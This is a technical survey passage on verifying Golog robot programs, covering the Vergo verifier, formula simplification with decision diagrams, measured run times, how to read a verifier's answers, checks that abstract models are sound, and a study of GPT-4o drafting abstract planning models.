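A strategy is useful only if the robot can tell which choice it prescribes. Hofmann and Claßen's strategies take the actual world as input, including facts that the initial axioms leave open. A robot that lacks these facts cannot follow such a strategy, just as the agent at the door could not choose between push and pull. In the warehouse, a strategy may skip the bubble wrap in worlds where nothing is fragile, but the robot cannot see what is in the box.

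De Giacomo and colleagues (2010) note the same difficulty and describe how to extract strategies only when the initial state is fully known. If some initial facts are unknown, the modeller has to check that every choice in the strategy depends only on facts the robot can find out. For the warehouse, the modeller can write a program that always adds bubble wrap and verify it for all initial worlds.

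### Controllers for timed requirements

Some choices are about when to act. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes a logistics robot whose camera needs time to start before the robot can grasp an object. The camera can also interfere with a machine's light barrier, so it should be off when the robot does not need it. A Golog program that treats grasping as a single action leaves out these details.

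Hofmann models the camera and other parts of the robot as timed automata and writes the requirements in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the temporal operators. The task is to synthesize a controller that runs the Golog program and satisfies the timing requirements whatever the environment does. In the clock theories of the previous section, by contrast, the robot controls every action and all the waiting.

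Hofmann proves that this synthesis problem is decidable and tests an algorithm on a camera scenario, with start-up times of one and five seconds, and on a household scenario. The algorithm does not scale well. A second method scales better because it makes simplifying assumptions that reduce the task to reachability in timed automata, which existing tools can solve.

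## Running a verifier and judging what its answer guarantees

Most of the decidability proofs in the previous sections describe algorithms that nobody seems to have turned into usable tools. The main exception is Vergo, a verification system that Jens Claßen began writing during his doctoral work. In *Vergo*, Claßen describes the code as a set of proofs of concept in constant progress. It contains the backward search over the characteristic graph, the finite abstraction for ground actions, and the synthesis method tested on the dish robot.

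Most Golog interpreters rely on Prolog's query evaluation, which treats everything it cannot derive as false. If the axioms leave open whether r1 contains a dirty dish, such an interpreter treats r1 as having none. Vergo uses Prolog only to rewrite formulas and passes every logical question to an automatic theorem prover, E by default or optionally Vampire. Its answers therefore cover every world the axioms allow.

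Leaving real time aside, the decidable cases compare with the available software as follows:

| Decidable case | Verifier |
|---|---|
| context-free or local effects, ground actions | Vergo |
| acyclic theories, ground actions | Vergo, but without a verification example |
| flat theories, ground actions | none known |
| description logic actions | none known |
| knowledge-based programs | none known |
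| DTGolog programs | none known |
| belief programs with a step limit | none known |
| bounded theories, and ConGolog programs over them | none known |
| online executions with bounded beliefs | none known |

Seven of the nine cases appear to have no implementation. Vergo covers the other two only partly, because its built-in model checker handles CTL while the theorems extend to CTL\*. The backward search can also be tried on theories outside these two cases, but it is then not guaranteed to terminate. Kmiec and Lespérance, in *Infinite States Verification in Game-Theoretic Logics*, present a verifier for infinite-state games between agents. Claßen notes that this verifier needs a completely specified state and does not detect convergence by itself.

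### What the user writes

The user describes the actions, fluents, program and temporal properties in a Prolog file. In formulas, `+`, `*` and `-` stand for "or", "and" and "not", so "some dish is dirty in r1 and not on the robot" becomes `some(X, dirty(X,r1) * -onrobot(X))`. For the coffee robot that comes with Vergo, three commands load the model, build the characteristic graph and check a property:

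```
?- [coffee_bat_fct].
?- construct_characteristic_graph(main).
?- verify(main,prop4,Truth).
```

Vergo has no detailed documentation, so a new user has to learn from the examples and the source code. Development seems to be continuing, as *vergo 0.1.1* (2025), the version used for the synthesis experiments, came out in January 2025 and was listed as active.

With Vergo's default prover, E, the termination guarantee may not hold. The theorems assume that every test of a two-variable formula ends, but E is a prover for full first-order logic and may run forever on such a test. Vergo can use a dedicated solver for two-variable logic instead, but the user has to install and select it.

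### How Vergo keeps formulas short

Claßen's first implementation failed because regression made the formulas too large for theorem provers to handle, not because it ran out of memory. Once the formulas reached a certain size, the prover E could not decide within a day whether two of them were equivalent. Vampire and iProver had the same problem.

Vergo now shortens formulas with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram represents a propositional formula as a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and software can store parts that several diagrams share only once. When fully reduced, two equivalent propositional formulas have the same diagram. To use this for first-order logic, Vergo treats quantified parts of a formula as single propositions, an idea it takes from Sanner and Boutilier. The following formula, adapted from Claßen's example, shows the steps:

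```
∃x. ( OnRobot(x) ∨ ∀y. (OnRobot(x) ∧ Fragile(x) ∧ ¬OnRobot(y)) )
```

1. Move each quantifier inwards as far as possible:

```
∃x. OnRobot(x)
    ∨ ( ∃x. (OnRobot(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∧ ∀y. ¬OnRobot(y) )
```

2. Let A stand for "something is on the robot" and B for "something fragile is on the robot". The last part means that nothing is on the robot, which is ¬A, so the formula becomes A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A).

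3. Build the diagram:

```
A?
├── yes: true
└── no:  B?
         ├── yes: true
         └── no:  false
```

4. Read off a shorter formula, A ∨ B.

5. Ask the theorem prover whether one part implies another. B implies A, so only A remains, and the whole formula reduces to ∃x. OnRobot(x).

The diagram alone would miss the last step, because it treats A and B as unrelated. For the same reason, Vergo still needs the prover to compare labels at the end of each round. Vergo also removes quantifiers where an equation fixes the variable's value, so ∃x. (x = d1 ∧ Fragile(x)) becomes Fragile(d1). Regression through ground actions produces many such equations.

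### Measured run times

Claßen tested the search on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 300 seconds per check. The times for the coffee robot, in seconds, were:

| Places in the queue | Can the queue be empty after one action? | Can it stay empty until the robot holds coffee? | Can the robot go forever without selecting anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
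| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | over 300 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.2 | over 300 |

Building the graph takes 0.07 seconds for every queue length, since the graph does not depend on the queue. The last question becomes hard because a formula for a queue with k occupied places needs k quantifiers. Claßen observed that both the size of the formulas and their deeply nested quantifiers slow the prover down.

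For the dish robot, the graph grows with the number of rooms and dishes, and the time for building it rises steeply (again in seconds):

| Rooms and dishes | Building the graph | Can a given cup stay dirty in a given room forever? | Can that cup become dirty somewhere? | Will some dish always become dirty eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
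| 5 and 5 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 10 and 10 | 163 | 0.59 | 1.1 | over 300 |

Vergo needs to build only one graph per program, which it can use for every requirement on that program. Claßen considers the examples fairly representative of what his group's household robot, Caesar, could do. But these questions are simple, with no nested path quantifiers or fairness assumptions, so the table doesn't include a time for "every reported dish eventually leaves its room".

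Claßen also tried the finite abstraction and found it far slower than the search. The abstraction method has to construct every abstract state, and local-effect theories can have doubly exponentially many, whereas the search explores only what it needs to check the requirement. A faster model checker would not help much, because most of the computation goes into building the abstraction.

### When the answer is yes

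A "yes" means the requirement holds in every world satisfying the axioms, including worlds with any number of unnamed dishes. It does not show that the axioms describe the office correctly, or that the requirement expresses what the modeller wanted.

One of Claßen's test questions is whether a certain cup in a certain room will eventually be clean, AF ¬Dirty(cup1, room1). His axioms state that the whole office is clean at the start, so the formula is already true then, whatever the robot does later. A modeller can detect such cases by replacing the robot's program with one that only waits. If the requirement still holds, the "yes" is no evidence that the robot's program does anything useful. This test adds to the earlier checks that the axioms are consistent, that the system cannot get stuck, and that the trigger of each requirement can occur.

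The answer also depends on several thousand lines of research software and a theorem prover, either of which may contain errors. For an important requirement, it makes sense to repeat the check with a second prover and, on a small instance, with the finite abstraction.

### When the answer is no

The search returns a condition on the initial state. An answer of "no" means that the initial axioms do not entail this condition, so the requirement may still be true in some of the worlds the axioms allow.

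Claßen's second question about the coffee robot is whether the queue can stay empty until the robot holds coffee. The robot picks up a cup only after selecting somebody, which requires a non-empty queue, so this is possible only if it holds coffee from the start. The search should therefore return the condition HoldingCoffee. The published initial axioms don't specify whether the robot starts with coffee, so neither the property nor its negation follows from them. Whenever a verifier rejects both, the modeller should look for a missing initial fact, in this case ¬HoldingCoffee.

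If the negation follows, or if the modeller has found a run that violates the requirement, the fault is in the program or in the model of the environment. If a dish stays in r1 because the robot picks r2 on every round, the program is at fault. If it stays there because people report dishes so fast that the robot never gets a turn, the model of the environment is at fault, since real people do not act infinitely fast.

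To tell the two apart, one can run the robot's program with the dish already dirty and no further requests. If the requirement still fails, the program needs repair. If it now holds, somebody has to judge whether the requests that made it fail could occur in the real office. Adding a precondition or fairness assumption that excludes them changes the verifier's answer from "no" to "yes", but the proof then applies only where that assumption is true.

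### When there is no answer

A search that reaches its time limit may never converge or may only be slow, and a theoretical argument can sometimes establish which. For the coffee robot with five places, the search for a run without selections took over 300 seconds. This search must converge, because the counting argument for two places still applies, with 36 cases to remove instead of 18. It is slow because the individual formulas are difficult. The dish robot with ten rooms and ten dishes also meets the restrictions that guarantee convergence. When a search is known to converge, a faster computer, another prover or a smaller instance may help.

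By contrast, more time does not help for the robot that may unload any dish, because each round adds one more dish to the count in its labels. The modeller can often spot such a pattern by inspecting a few successive labels, and can then restrict the pick, bound the number of dishes, or look for an invariant.

### Where the model and the robot differ

Even a correct "yes" for a sensible requirement concerns the model, and a real robot can depart from it in several ways.

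**Actions that fail.** In the model, load(d1, r1) always puts the dish on the tray, but a real gripper sometimes drops it. Hofmann points out that the robot's low-level control software cannot correct this if the arm cannot reach objects on the ground, so the program has to account for it. A modeller can replace load(x, y) with the choice load(x, y) | drop(x, y), where drop leaves the dish on the floor. Verification then covers runs in which the robot drops every dish. It can no longer be proved that every dirty dish reaches the kitchen unless the robot can recover and the modeller limits how often it drops a dish.

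Verification can miss failures caused by exogenous events that the model omits. Suppose the robot loads a dish only if fewer than five are on its tray. Verification then confirms that the tray never holds more than five, but the requirement fails if a colleague puts a sixth dish on a full tray. Adding an action putOnTray(x) to the environment's program reveals this failure, and the designer has to decide whether to prevent colleagues from adding dishes or build a stronger tray.

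A verifier can miss an error when the program can pick from only a short list of objects. Suppose the tray has room for two dishes, the program never counts them, and the model lets the robot choose only between d1 and d2. If the tray starts empty, "at most two dishes are on the robot" holds whatever the program does. If a third dish is added to the list, the verifier finds the overloaded tray. The list should therefore contain more objects than any limit in the requirement, though even then the result does not prove anything about an office with more dishes than the list names.

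Verification does not cover low-level behaviour that the model leaves out. For example, the robot Caesar has to calibrate its arm before using it, and must do this before driving up to a table because the arm swings around during calibration. If grasp(x) is a single action, the model contains no calibration. Verification may then confirm that the robot grasps every cup without collisions, while the real robot calibrates its arm at the table and knocks the cups over.

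Robots usually have three layers of software, which hide low-level details on purpose. The program at the top issues a grasp command, the middle layer carries it out by combining simpler behaviours, and the lowest layer controls the motors and sensors. The middle layer cannot calibrate in advance because it does not receive the program's next command ahead of time. Hofmann also mentions a rule that the arm must never hold a heavy object for more than ten seconds, since this may overload it. Verifying this rule requires a model that includes the arm and time.

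### Connecting the program to the platform

Hofmann's methods for timed requirements, from the previous section, address this gap. The programmer can keep writing grasp(x), and the methods add the platform's actions, such as calibration, at the right moments. The result satisfies the constraints by construction if the timed automata describe the hardware correctly.

To handle noisy sensors and motors, Hofmann uses two programs at different levels. The upper program has no probabilities, so ordinary planning and program execution methods apply to it. Each of its actions stands for a lower-level program, such as one that moves the robot, measures its distance to a wall and corrects its position. A bisimulation between the two levels guarantees that they are equivalent. Hofmann demonstrates this on the example of a robot driving towards a wall.

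### Checking that an abstract model is sound

The same idea works without probabilities. In 2017 Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance defined when an abstract action theory correctly represents a detailed one. A refinement mapping translates each abstract action into a Golog program over the detailed theory and each abstract fluent into a formula. The abstract theory is sound if every world of the detailed theory has a matching abstract world in which the corresponding actions are possible and have corresponding effects.

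As an example, an abstract model of the dish robot might replace the dirty dishes in r1 by their number n:

| Abstract model | Detailed model |
|---|---|
| the number n | how many x satisfy DirtyDish(x, r1) |
| the action collect, possible if n > 0, which lowers n by 1 | πx. DirtyDish(x, r1)?; load(x, r1) |

This abstraction is sound if the number of dishes is finite and loading is always possible. Without the test DirtyDish(x, r1)?, the detailed program could load a dish that was not dirty in r1. The number of dirty dishes in the abstract model would then fall by one while the real number stayed the same.

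Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, check soundness automatically. Generalized planning looks for one plan that solves a whole family of problems, such as clearing a block however many others are stacked above it. Their system verifies four conditions with the solver Z3:

- The detailed initial axioms imply the translated abstract ones.
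- The program for an abstract action can run exactly when the action's translated precondition holds.
- Every run of that program has the translated effects.
- The translated abstract goal implies the real goal.

For the second and third conditions, the system regresses formulas through whole programs. These programs must not contain loops, abstract actions must have a single outcome, and numbers may change only by one at a time. The user also supplies facts that hold in every reachable situation, for example, that no block is above itself.

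The system confirmed that all seven abstractions in its test set were sound, taking 3.5 to 10.2 seconds for each. Three came from earlier work and four were written by hand. Because the set contained no unsound abstractions, the experiments do not show how well the system detects them. An answer of "True" guarantees soundness, but the four conditions are stricter than soundness requires, so an abstraction that gets "False" may still be sound. "Unknown" means that Z3 ran out of time.

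In *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compute the abstract theory from a detailed theory and refinement mapping that the user provides, instead of checking a given abstract theory. The method builds the abstract axioms from facts about how actions change numbers. For example, if an action always makes exactly one more object satisfy the formula behind a number, the abstract action adds 1 to that number. The mapping must meet six restrictions, four of which cannot be checked from its form alone. They leave checking these four automatically and implementing the method to future work. Each abstract action must also correspond to a single detailed action with a test in front, as in the program for collect, so the method does not apply to a grasp that consists of calibrating, reaching and closing the gripper.

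Even a sound abstraction matches the abstract and detailed models only before and after each abstract action, and the abstract model omits what happens during the action. To verify a requirement such as "the arm never touches the table", one also has to verify the detailed program for every abstract action.

### Drafting abstract models with a language model

Someone still has to write the abstract model, and *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tests whether a language model can do it. The language model receives a detailed model in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and a sentence about what to leave out. For example, the abstract model might combine entering a user name and entering a password into one login action. The experiments ran OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each of 35 new examples.

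Human experts scored how many of the required changes were correct, and a validation tool checked for syntax errors. The table shows the average for each kind of example. For the first row, the prompt contained only instructions, and for the others it also contained one worked example.

| Task | Required changes made correctly | Range between examples | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop a detail, such as a room's view | 99.7% | 97–100% | 0 in 50 runs |
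| merge alternative actions | 97% | 87–100% | 4 in 40 runs |
| merge a sequence of actions | 80% | 48–100% | 7 in 55 runs |
| merge alternative sequences | 61% | 44–70% | 49 in 30 runs |

GPT-4o handled actions better than their associated predicates. When it merged a sequence of actions, it often failed to combine several detailed conditions into one abstract condition. In one delivery example, it merged picking up an order and delivering it into a single action, where the experts expected two. It also used "or" in preconditions although the prompt forbade this, and its explanations did not always match the model it produced.

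GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these error rates are probably much too high for current models. A robot programmer needs the hardest kinds of abstraction in the table, since a grasp is a sequence of steps and often has alternatives. Drafts with errors can still be useful if a checker rejects every unsound one. But the prompts did not ask for a refinement mapping, and nobody checked whether the results were sound. The language model or the programmer would have to supply the mapping before a system like the one by Cui and colleagues could check a draft.
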